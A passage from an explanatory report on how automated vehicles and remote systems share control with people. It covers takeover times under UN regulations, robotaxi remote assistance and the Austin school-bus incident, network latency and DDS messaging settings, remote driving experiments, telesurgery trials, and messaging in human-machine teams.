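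Later work supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 51 experiments and included measures of how well people drove after taking over. Drivers performed worse if they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same senses and movements as driving. There was only weak evidence that shorter warnings worsened performance, and extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference.

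Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but many need longer to understand the traffic. The attention check in Regulation 157 helps because it prevents a driver from taking over while looking at a phone. However, gaze shows only where drivers are looking, not whether they understand the traffic. A longer warning would be better when the car can foresee the handover, and the regulation allows this because ten seconds is a minimum.

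### The 2026 UN regulation

A UN vehicle standards forum later adopted rules for cars that don't need a driver, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and late revisions changed its fallback requirements, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

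Regulation 157 prescribes a number of seconds, whereas the new rules mainly require the manufacturer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also has to run a safety management system to support that argument. For a car that sometimes asks a person for help, a convincing safety case would have to cover how long the car waits and what it does if nobody answers.

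### Asking a question instead of handing over control

The idea that a vehicle could ask a person for information and keep driving goes back to Terrence Fong, a roboticist who called it "collaborative control" in a 2001 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Until then, a person who operated a robot remotely usually gave it orders, and the robot waited when it ran into trouble. Fong's robots could ask the person for help with seeing and judging. A robot that could not tell whether an obstacle was passable sent a picture and asked. It used the answer if one came and otherwise decided for itself. Each question had a priority and an expiry time, and the robot took account of the person's expertise.

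In *Robot, asker of questions* (2003), Fong, Thorpe and Baur reported a user study of the system. The dialogue helped people understand what problems the robot was having. The study also found that human help is limited, so the system has to manage it carefully, for the reasons given in the queueing calculations above.

Remote assistance for driverless cars works in much the same way. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and their replies describe an exchange with six steps:

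1. Trigger: the car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl before asking. Waymo's cars may ask even when the software could confidently proceed.
2. Assignment: software passes the request to a free assistant. At Waymo, assistants wait in a shared pool and receive only the kinds of request for which the company has certified them.
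3. Context: the car sends what the assistant needs to judge the situation. Motional's cars add a proposed plan. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car intends to do.
4. Answer: the assistant answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. Check: the car compares the advice with its current surroundings. May Mobility's cars can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.
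6. Release: the assistant returns to the pool, and the company keeps a record of the exchange.

The arrangement combines several rules for sharing authority. May Mobility's cars have advance permission for ordinary driving, but a remote assistant must approve any manoeuvre outside a car's "pre-approved driving behavior". The car also has a veto, since it can refuse to carry out what the assistant suggests.

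Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. The software agents described earlier similarly withdraw a question once they have found the answer. Asking so readily saves time on each trip, but it also gives assistants many questions that turn out not to matter, and the Claude Code experiment showed how that can wear down attention.

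The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since dropped to about 6 per cent. The company did not publish the number of requests, so the total may have fallen a lot or hardly at all. If the software has learned to handle the easy cases, the remaining requests will probably be harder and take longer to answer.

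### When no answer comes

Under both arrangements, the fallback action is usually a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition. Aurora has made it a design requirement that its driverless trucks remain safe if an assistant does not respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the car stopped and may send staff to it.

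"Minimal" is relative to the other options at that moment. A car on the hard shoulder is in far less danger than one standing in a motorway lane, but under the original Regulation 157, cars stopped in their own lane. Waymo has a tool for this problem that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

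Tesla goes further by letting its assistants, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that it does not have to stay in a bad position until someone arrives. Network delay matters much more under direct control, because the assistant is then driving the car.

A stopped car can also endanger other people. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026. Its supporters want national standards to keep autonomous vehicles (AVs) from obstructing emergency services. A robotaxi that has stopped in its safe state can block a fire engine, and waiting for a remote assistant delays the crew when they urgently need to get through.

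Another objection, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is that the plan to pull over assumes the car can find and reach a safe place without the help it has just failed to get. This concern is fair if the car requested help because it could not interpret the road, but less serious if it can interpret the road and cannot tell, for example, whether a traffic officer is waving it through.

### What the companies' delays measure

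Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case delays. The table shows the times for a message to travel one way.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms (median) | not given |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms (median) | not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
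| Motional, car to assistant | 300 ms | not given |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 ms | not given |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold, because no federal standard exists. The companies' figures are hard to compare because Waymo reports medians, Zoox reports only a worst case, and a company that admits to 500 ms may have been more candid than its competitors. The 300 ms delay that Markey's office cites as potentially dangerous comes from research on remote driving, in which a person steers, so it does not show how much delay is safe when a person answers a question.

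Senator Markey had also asked for two more useful figures, how long a person takes to start work on a car's request and how long the car takes to act on the person's input. No company published numbers for either. Waymo came closest, telling Markey that the average time from request to advice, including transmission and the assistant's review, is "a matter of seconds". If that means 5 s, the two 150 ms transmissions to and from a US assistant account for 6 per cent of it. Moving the assistant abroad would add 0.2 s, which would hardly affect a car waiting at the kerb but would let a car moving at 50 km/h travel 2.8 m further.

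Staffing affects the delay more than distance does. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The team that deals with collisions and the police works only in the United States.

The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. Suppose a request takes 30 s to handle and assistants should be busy no more than half the time, to keep the queue short. Seventy assistants could then answer 70 requests a minute, or one for every 5.7 miles the fleet drives. This estimates their capacity, and the actual number of requests may be far lower. Every company refused to tell Markey how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't check whether staffing is adequate.

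A shared pool of assistants copes better with bursts of requests than giving each assistant a fixed group of cars, because any free assistant can take the next request. Zoox also watches how busy its assistants are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of requests by taking robotaxis out of service.

Working conditions also differ. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional's assessment includes the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Rewarding speed makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but when a car has stopped safely and the question concerns a child's safety, a slower, more careful answer would usually be better.

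### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that order other traffic to stop. The weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, based partly on video.

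An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger cars then passed the school bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passenger car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

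The car had correctly detected the bus, stopped and queried a remote assistant, and it was in no danger where it stood. Waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, so it did not need a fast answer, or any answer at all. But a wrong "No" could have led it to drive among children crossing the road.

The prompt's wording may have made a mistake more likely because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions about the bus and its signals would have required the assistant to look for each, and would have made a wrong answer easier to trace.

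Senator Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo replied to Markey that its software can reject suggestions, and gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Zoox likewise told him that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

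Both sides are partly right, because the check works better for some kinds of advice than for others. When an assistant suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect and refuse to follow it if a cyclist is in the way. When the car asks about a fact it is unsure of, it has much less information to check the answer against. In Austin, the path past the bus was probably clear when the car set off. Driving along it was still illegal and dangerous, but the wrong answer had led the car to disregard the reason.

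The car could still have given some weight to its software's estimate. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that a school bus has its signals on, and that assistants get such questions wrong 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", there is still a 16 per cent chance that the signals are on. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce that to 0.4 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently, but the same poor picture could mislead both. A car that has already stopped would lose only a few seconds by getting a second opinion, and little more by waiting until the bus moves.

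Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Nobody has ruled that out, but it seems unlikely. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier should normally have shown the same signals. The assistant who made the Austin error was in Michigan, so the error doesn't support Markey's criticism of Waymo's Philippine centres, where staff hold local rather than US driving licences. That criticism may be justified on other grounds.

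### What investigators have established

The NTSB has established the order of events, the wording of the prompt and the answer. As of September 2026, its account was still preliminary and the agency had not determined a probable cause. The published account does not include the assistant's reason for answering "No", the image the assistant saw, the time taken to answer, or the software's confidence before it sent the prompt. It is therefore too early to blame carelessness, a bad image, time pressure or the design of the question.

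Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. The first federal investigation, in October 2025, followed a case in Atlanta in which a car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to pupils who were getting off. A software release that spread through the fleet in September 2025 had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then calculated that they might be in its way, so they moved off, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

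The Austin case happened eight weeks after that update. A person's wrong answer led to the same result as the earlier software fault, so correcting how the software handled buses would not necessarily have prevented it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the company said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet established why these later incidents happened, so the number that involved a remote assistant's answer is unknown. Opening a recall query also doesn't mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant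 improvements and received no citations since March. The absence of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that the problem is gone, because a citation depends on somebody recording and reporting the violation.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's vehicles do better than human drivers near school buses. Education Week (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in January that its record around school buses was better than human drivers'. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times worse. People break this law too; five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus. Settling the question would require the number of school buses each group encountered and the number it passed illegally, counted in the same way.

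Remote assistants have a different role after a collision. Later in January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a child near a primary school, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb. The car had to brake on its own because a request to Michigan could not have been answered in time.

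### Proposed rules for remote assistance

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry and says he is working on legislation to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November 2026, is more specific. It would let the city's transport regulator limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require operators to hold a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

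Limiting hours or the number of cars per operator could reduce fatigue and queues, if the regulator can see how many requests each person handles. A licence requirement would ensure that assistants have passed a test on the rules of the road. Whether any of these measures would have prevented the Austin error depends on why the assistant answered "No". Better working conditions would help if the cause was fatigue or haste. If the picture was unclear, the car would have to be changed, either to send a better picture or to stay where it was.

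## Carrying messages over the network

Network delay matters most when someone remotely steers a car or operates on a patient, because each correction depends on seeing the effect of the last one. Messages can also arrive out of order or get lost, so engineers have to decide in advance how the equipment at each end will respond.

### From the camera to the screen and back

The measurements that Provost and colleagues made in the Luxembourg research car also show why the delay varies from one message to the next:

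1. Capture: the camera software releases a frame every 30 ms, so an event just after one frame waits almost 30 ms for the next.
2. Sending: compressed frames averaged 20.8 kilobits but ranged from about 10 to 50. At the measured rate of 1,376 kilobits a second, a frame takes between 7 and 36 ms to send.
3. Display: the monitor redraws its picture 60 times a second, which adds up to 17 ms.
4. Return: software at the operator's desk and in the car each handles steering commands once every 10 ms.

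Waiting for the next cycle can therefore add between 0 and about 67 ms, even on a perfect network. Engineers call this variation jitter. Mobile networks add more jitter when the signal is weak, when other users fill the queue, or when the car moves from one mast to the next. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites drive tests on American 4G networks with an average latency of 82 ms and a standard deviation of 30 ms.

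Messages go missing when interference damages them beyond repair or a full queue discards them. A receiver can hide jitter, the variation in delay, by holding early messages back. If delays range from 30 to 90 ms, it can release every message exactly 90 ms after it was sent. The operator then gets a steady picture with a longer average delay, but a message that takes 100 ms arrives too late to use.

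### Faster networks

The 5G standards include a low-latency mode, ultra-reliable low-latency communication. It uses shorter time slots, lets a device transmit without first sending the mast a request, and can send the same data by two routes. Its design target is 1 ms across the radio link, but public networks are much slower. In Luxembourg, the median time from turning the remote wheel to seeing the result was 498 ms on 5G and 516 ms on 4G. The 5G service still ran on the 4G core network, so this comparison does not test the low-latency mode. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* reports a network round trip of 47 ms in an earlier trial of the car, less than a tenth of the 498 ms delay.

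A consistent delay can matter more than a short one. In another test by the Luxembourg group, *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025), Wi-Fi had a lower median delay than 5G but more very long delays. The group's sensor registered movement late, which inflated the total delays, though on both networks.

Wired networks can guarantee a maximum delay. On ordinary Ethernet, an urgent message may have to wait at each switch behind a full-size packet, which takes 0.12 ms to send at 100 megabits a second, or behind a queue of them. Time-sensitive networking, a group of Ethernet standards for factories and vehicles, gives all the switches a common clock and reserves regular time windows for urgent messages. The worst-case delay is then known in advance, but only within a network that one organisation controls.

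An operator can rent a long-distance line with reserved capacity. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports average round trips on such lines in China of 20.1 ms over 1,000 km and 47.5 ms over 2,800 km. The standard deviation was below 0.1 ms on three of the four routes. Light takes about 28 ms to travel 2,800 km and back through glass fibre, so better equipment could remove less than half of the 47.5 ms delay.

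### Resending lost data or sending only the newest

Most internet traffic uses one of two protocols, TCP or UDP. TCP numbers the data, resends whatever goes missing and delivers everything in order, so one lost packet holds up all those behind it. UDP sends each packet once, so a lost packet doesn't delay later ones, but the receiver has to cope with gaps.

The choice between UDP and TCP depends on whether each message replaces the last. If a car receives a steering angle every 10 ms, a lost one is out of date before a copy could arrive. No later message replaces an order to stop, so the sender should repeat it until the car confirms it. The Luxembourg car sent video by UDP and commands by TCP. It was parked and probably lost few packets, so the test doesn't show how much TCP would delay steering commands on a stretch of road with a poor connection.

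Many robots let engineers make this choice separately for each kind of data. They run ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used set of robot software that relies on a communication standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). A program publishes data under a named topic, such as "position", and every program that has subscribed to the topic receives it. Lee, Kang and Park (2025), in *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies*, explain 16 of the standard's settings. Six of them matter most for urgent decisions:

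| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Resends lost messages, or sends each one once |
| History | Stores every message, or only the latest few |
| Deadline | Raises an alarm at both ends if no new message comes within a set interval |
| Lifespan | Deletes a message when a set time has passed since its time stamp |
| Liveliness | Reports a sender as gone after a set time without a sign of life |
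| Ownership strength | Accepts only the highest-ranked active sender when several control the same thing |

Ownership strength gives one sender priority over another. If a remote operator outranks a car's planning software, the car follows the operator, and DDS switches to the software when the operator's station stops sending. This resembles a transfer-of-control strategy, except that DDS chooses the sender only by rank and connection, not by who would decide best. The DDS standard also lets a designer mark some data as urgent for transport, which helps only if the network equipment acts on the mark.

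The settings can also conflict. If a receiver requires an update every 50 ms and the sender is set to offer one every 100 ms, DDS does not connect them, and the engineers may not find out until the robot is running. Resending also fails if the sender stores only its latest message, because the next message overwrites it. This is harmless for a position but loses a step from a list of instructions. Lee and colleagues drew up 41 rules for such conflicts and wrote a program that checks a configuration before anyone uses it.

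### What resending costs

DDS resends lost messages in rounds. The sender regularly announces the numbers of the messages it has sent, the receiver replies with the numbers it is missing, and the sender sends those messages again. A lost message is therefore not resent until after the next announcement.

Suppose the sender makes an announcement every 100 ms and the network loses one packet in ten. To replace a lost message, the announcement, the reply and the new copy must all get through, which happens in 73 per cent of rounds (0.9³). A lost message waits an average of 50 ms for the first announcement and another 100 ms for each failed round, so its average delay is about 87 ms. The average across all messages is less than 9 ms, but about one message in 37 arrives more than 100 ms late. If the receiver must process messages in order, the messages behind a late one are delayed too.

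Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2*, built a fuller model of this process and tested it in 270 combinations of loss rate, message size and timing. For each combination, they sent 5,000 messages between two computers connected by cable and deliberately dropped 5 to 25 per cent of the packets. The model's predictions of average delay were off by an average of about 2 per cent.

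Packet loss affected large messages most. With 5 per cent loss, a message that fills ten packets has a 60 per cent chance of arriving complete at the first attempt. DDS has no information about how the network layer below it has divided a message, so one missing packet can make it resend the whole message and flood a link that is already performing poorly. The researchers recommend keeping each DDS message smaller than a packet and sending announcements twice as often as new data. Their model leaves out queues and interference, so delays on a busy radio link would probably be longer than it predicts.

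### Age of information

Age of information is the time since the newest message received was generated at its source. It measures how current the receiver's information is at any moment, while latency measures the delay of a single message. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Kaul, Yates and Gruteser with introducing the measure in 2012.

Suppose a car sends its position every 100 ms and each update takes 50 ms to arrive. The information is 50 ms old on arrival. It goes on ageing until the next update replaces it 100 ms later, so the age rises from 50 to 150 ms and then drops back to 50. If one update goes missing, the age climbs to 250 ms. In general,

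peak age = delay + interval × (updates lost in a row + 1)

At 50 km/h, the car is 2.1 m from its last known position when the latest update is 150 ms old, and 3.5 m away when it is 250 ms old. A monitor that times only the messages that arrive would report a delay of 50 ms throughout. The average age gives little more warning, since it rises only from 100 to 111 ms if the network loses one update in ten at random. A designer should therefore set a limit on the peak age.

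Sending updates more often makes the information fresher only until the link gets busy, after which new updates wait behind old ones. In the single-server queue that earlier represented an operator answering requests, with updates created at random moments, the average age is

age = S (1 + 1/ρ + ρ² / (1 − ρ))

where S is the average time to send an update and ρ is the share of time the link is busy. If S is 10 ms, the average age is 110 ms when the link is busy 10 per cent of the time, 35 ms at 53 per cent, which is the best value, and 102 ms at 90 per cent. Nine times as many updates then make hardly any difference. Discarding a waiting update as soon as a newer one is ready avoids most of the problem, and a DDS history of one message does roughly that.

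### Rejecting late commands

Stale information can mislead an operator, but a stale command can steer a car directly into danger. A receiver can reject one if every command includes a sequence number and the time of its creation. The car makes two checks before it acts:

1. It compares the sequence number with that of the last command it carried out, and discards anything that is not newer.
2. It subtracts the time stamp from the time on its own clock, and discards anything older than a set limit.

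The first check catches duplicates and commands that arrive after newer ones, but it misses a delay that affects every command equally. If a car comes out of a tunnel and receives two seconds of stored steering commands in order, only the second check stops it from following them.

The second check needs the clocks at both ends to agree. With GPS receivers at both ends, the Luxembourg clocks differed by an average of 0.003 ms. The group's earlier method, which set the clocks over the network, was usually accurate to 0.3 or 0.4 ms and occasionally 4 ms out. Either method is easily accurate enough for a 200 ms limit. An unsynchronised clock is a bigger risk. If the car's clock is 200 ms behind, a command that is 300 ms old appears to be 100 ms old.

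An operator may also send a command in response to outdated video. If the video took 400 ms to reach the operator, a steering command timestamped on departure still looks recent when it reaches the car. If the command included the number of the video frame on screen when the operator acted, the car could work out the total delay from capturing that frame to receiving the command.

### When the connection goes silent

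A car receives nothing both when the operator sends no commands and when the link is broken, so the operator's station sends regular "still connected" signals. If it sends one every 100 ms and the car treats the link as lost after three missing signals in a row, the car detects a break in 200 to 300 ms. At 50 km/h, it travels 3 to 4 m in that time.

Waiting for only two missing signals would save 100 ms but cause many more false alarms. If the network loses 1 per cent of signals at random, the two-signal rule stops the car needlessly three or four times an hour, and the three-signal rule about once in 28 hours. Real losses come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this under both rules. The right setting also depends on the purpose. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a control centre greys out a robot on its map after five seconds of silence, but a car at 50 km/h would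 travel 69 m in that time.

A signal also shows only that whatever sent it is working. In the default DDS mode, the communication software sends the signals automatically, so they can continue after the steering program has frozen. A stricter mode requires a signal from each data source. Neither mode shows whether a person is at the desk. That requires a separate check, such as a pedal the operator has to keep pressed.

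When a remotely driven car stops receiving signals, it takes its fallback action. A test case from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, requires the vehicle to make a safety stop when commands are 150 ms late. An uncrewed aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it usually follows a route that its operators loaded before take-off. A car can also slow down before the link fails. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) presents an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as network latency rises. For example, to travel no more than 2 m during a signal's round trip, a car can drive at 36 km/h if the round trip takes 200 ms, but only 18 km/h if it takes 400 ms.

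### Move and wait

In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, the latter also a co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, studied people at MIT who operated mechanical arms through an artificial delay. The operators made a short movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next. They could do precise work this way, but they took longer, and the extra time was proportional to the number of waits:

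completion time = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

A task that takes 30 s without delay and involves ten waits takes 35 s with a half-second delay and 60 s with a three-second delay. Later experiments at MIT confirmed this pattern for arms that could move and turn in every direction, and found that delay most affected the parts of a task that needed the most precision.

By the equation, giving the machine larger instructions should shorten the task, because the operator waits less often. The MIT researchers tried this by letting operators run automatic programs on the remote machine one after another, and the results suggested that it helped with tasks that were hard to control directly. If larger instructions cut the ten waits to two, the task takes 36 s with the three-second delay.

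The same reasoning applies to a car, which can't always stop and wait. An operator who steers may send a command every 10 ms, so a half-second delay leaves 50 commands in transit. At 18 km/h, an operator who picks waypoints 20 m ahead needs to send one only every four seconds, which is eight times the delay. A goal, such as "go round the block", may last for minutes. But a car can follow a waypoint or a goal only if its software can still steer and avoid obstacles. If the fault is in that software, direct steering may be the only help a person can give.

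In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) used miniature vehicles to study intermediate designs, which let the operator set the path and speed separately instead of steering live.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display compensates for delay by showing where the vehicle will probably be when the operator's next command takes effect. The software starts from the last reported position, adds the effect of commands already on their way, and draws an outline of the vehicle ahead of its position in the video. At 18 km/h with a half-second delay, the outline is 2.5 m ahead. The operator can steer the outline without waiting for the video to show the vehicle's response.

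The prediction is most reliable for the vehicle itself, because the software has the operator's commands. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb after the camera took the picture does not appear at all, and can walk about 0.7 m during the half-second delay. The clear outline may therefore make an operator too confident that the road ahead is free. If the software uses a delay of 0.5 s when the true delay is 0.7 s, it draws the outline 1 m too far back.

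Some robotic systems let the operator work in a complete simulation of the remote site. The robot receives the operator's instructions after the network delay and carries them out. If it meets something that differs from the simulation, it reports back, and the simulation resets to the point where the error occurred. By then the operator may have completed several more steps in the simulation that the robot has not carried out, so this method suits predictable places, such as a sealed tank or a spacecraft, better than a street.

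### Remote driving at about 300 ms

In 2019, Neumeier and colleagues reported one of the best-known experiments on delay in remote driving, and Neumeier's thesis reprints it. Twenty-eight people used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to drive a simulated car. The researchers added 0, 150 or 300 ms of delay in each direction, or 0, 300 or 600 ms per round trip. The equipment added another 67 ms. The table gives median results.

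| Measure | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed between pylons | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Largest steering angle between pylons | 24° | 28° | 35° |
| Speed on a winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

On the pylon course, even the shorter delay made people drive significantly more slowly and steer more sharply. On the winding road, only the longer delay had a clear effect on speed, and neither delay had a significant effect on parking. Neumeier judges that a round trip below 300 ms is sufficient for skilled, trained operators, but the researchers didn't test this directly. Their participants were ordinary drivers, and they tested no constant delay between 0 and 300 ms. Slowing down is a sensible response to delay, so a lower speed doesn't by itself mean the driving was less safe.

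The 300 ms figure, which Senator Markey's office also used, is easy to misread. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues list the delays in this experiment as 0, 150 and 300 ms without mentioning that they applied in each direction, so a designer could take 300 ms as the total when it was really 600 ms. Other limits need similar care. Provost and colleagues cite one study in which performance began to suffer at 100 ms and became unacceptable at 500 ms, but it concerned multiplayer computer games. They cite another that recommends a maximum of 170 ms.

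More recent experiments only partly agree. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 ms and found that performance was maintained at delays of up to 300 ms. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive past obstacles, roadworks and pedestrians in a simulator that already had a delay of 413 ms. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms and varied the video quality. The longer delay led to more steering corrections but no reliable change in speed. With 300 ms added, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition when drivers had the better of the two degraded pictures, but the researchers could not show this for the poorer picture.

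These results are weak evidence that long delays are safe. Even the shortest total delay was longer than the 300 ms that Neumeier recommends, so the experiment could not show how much worse people do than with a good connection. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 ms added as with 100 ms, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also propose using heart rate as an early warning of overload, but their published figures show heart rate and the interval between heartbeats rising together. A faster heart rate means shorter intervals, so this finding needs checking.

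Earlier studies found that a varying delay is worse than a constant one. Neumeier could not confirm this, but tested the varying delay on a different road, so this question is also unsettled. For now, a round-trip delay of 300 ms, including cameras, screens and steering, is a reasonable upper limit when planning ordinary remote driving. Tight manoeuvres need a shorter delay or a lower speed.

### Remote surgery

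Surgeons have less room for error than drivers, but they can choose their network and schedule the operation. Early reports of remote surgery involved few patients and measured delay in different ways. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists two series of operations that used the same model of robot over 5G at distances of just under 200 km. One reported a total latency of 31.5 ms and the other 176 ms. Distance can't explain the difference, and the first figure may cover only the network. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-hospital trial with no comparison group.

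The trial by Wang and colleagues is stronger because it assigned patients at random. It ran at five Chinese hospitals from December 2023 to June 2024 and enrolled 72 patients who needed the prostate or part of a kidney removed. Half were assigned to a surgeon in another city and half to a surgeon in the same hospital, all using the same kind of robot. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps without serious injury, a change of method or a postponement caused by the equipment.

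All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure was due to a crushed cable, which the team found before giving the anaesthetic. The researchers had decided in advance to accept remote surgery if its success rate was no more than 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery. Across all 72 patients, the estimated difference ranged from 3 points lower to 15 points higher, which met that standard. Blood loss, complications and recovery were also similar.

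Thirty-two successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9 per cent. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which kind of operation they had performed, and at least one author was affiliated with the robot's manufacturer. Every surgeon had also completed more than 500 robotic operations. More importantly for questions of delay, the network was excellent. No route averaged a round trip above 47.5 ms, and operations lost an average of no more than 1.5 video frames each. The trial shows that surgeons can operate well over a fast, steady line, but not how they would cope with a 300 ms delay or a mobile connection.

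A smaller series from Brazil is closer to everyday conditions. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five operations over an institution's existing wired network, with an average latency of 12 ms. The surgeons completed four remotely and safely converted the fifth to a local operation.

In the Chinese trial, a surgeon beside the patient could take over at a second console if the link failed. This is a much better fallback than stopping halfway, but it requires a surgeon at the patient's hospital who can finish the operation, and the hospitals that most need remote surgery don't have one.

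## What the machine and the operator tell each other

A message can cross a network in milliseconds but go unread for several seconds. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, measured this delay in a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft. Twenty teams of three flew the same missions, ten talking over an intercom and ten typing. Recipients opened typed messages an average of 10.5 s after they were sent, but heard speech immediately. The two groups' scores did not differ reliably, but teams with shorter waits tended to score higher.

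If a question and its answer each wait 10.5 s, the exchange takes 21 s, not counting typing. Cutting the network delay from 150 ms to 20 ms each way would save about a quarter of a second. Sending the information before anyone asks for it would save 10.5 s, because no question is needed.

### Telling and asking

Researchers who study teams call unprompted information "pushed" and requested information "pulled". To pull a fact, a person has to notice that it is missing, write a question, and wait for a colleague to read it and reply. A pushed fact can arrive before the decision starts, so delivering it uses none of the time available for the decision. But the sender has to predict what the other person will need, and even a useless message takes time to read.

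Suppose an unprompted message takes 2 s to read, and asking for the same fact takes 25 s in all. Sending the message unprompted then saves time on average if the recipient has more than an 8 per cent (2/25) chance of needing the fact. The threshold is higher for someone who supervises many machines, because the other machines wait while that person reads.

### The synthetic teammate experiments

The ground station was part of a project to build a program that could fill one of the team's three roles. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a photographer takes pictures of 11 or 12 targets in a 40-minute mission. Each target needs three exchanges in order. First the navigator gives the pilot the target's details, then the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude, and finally the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

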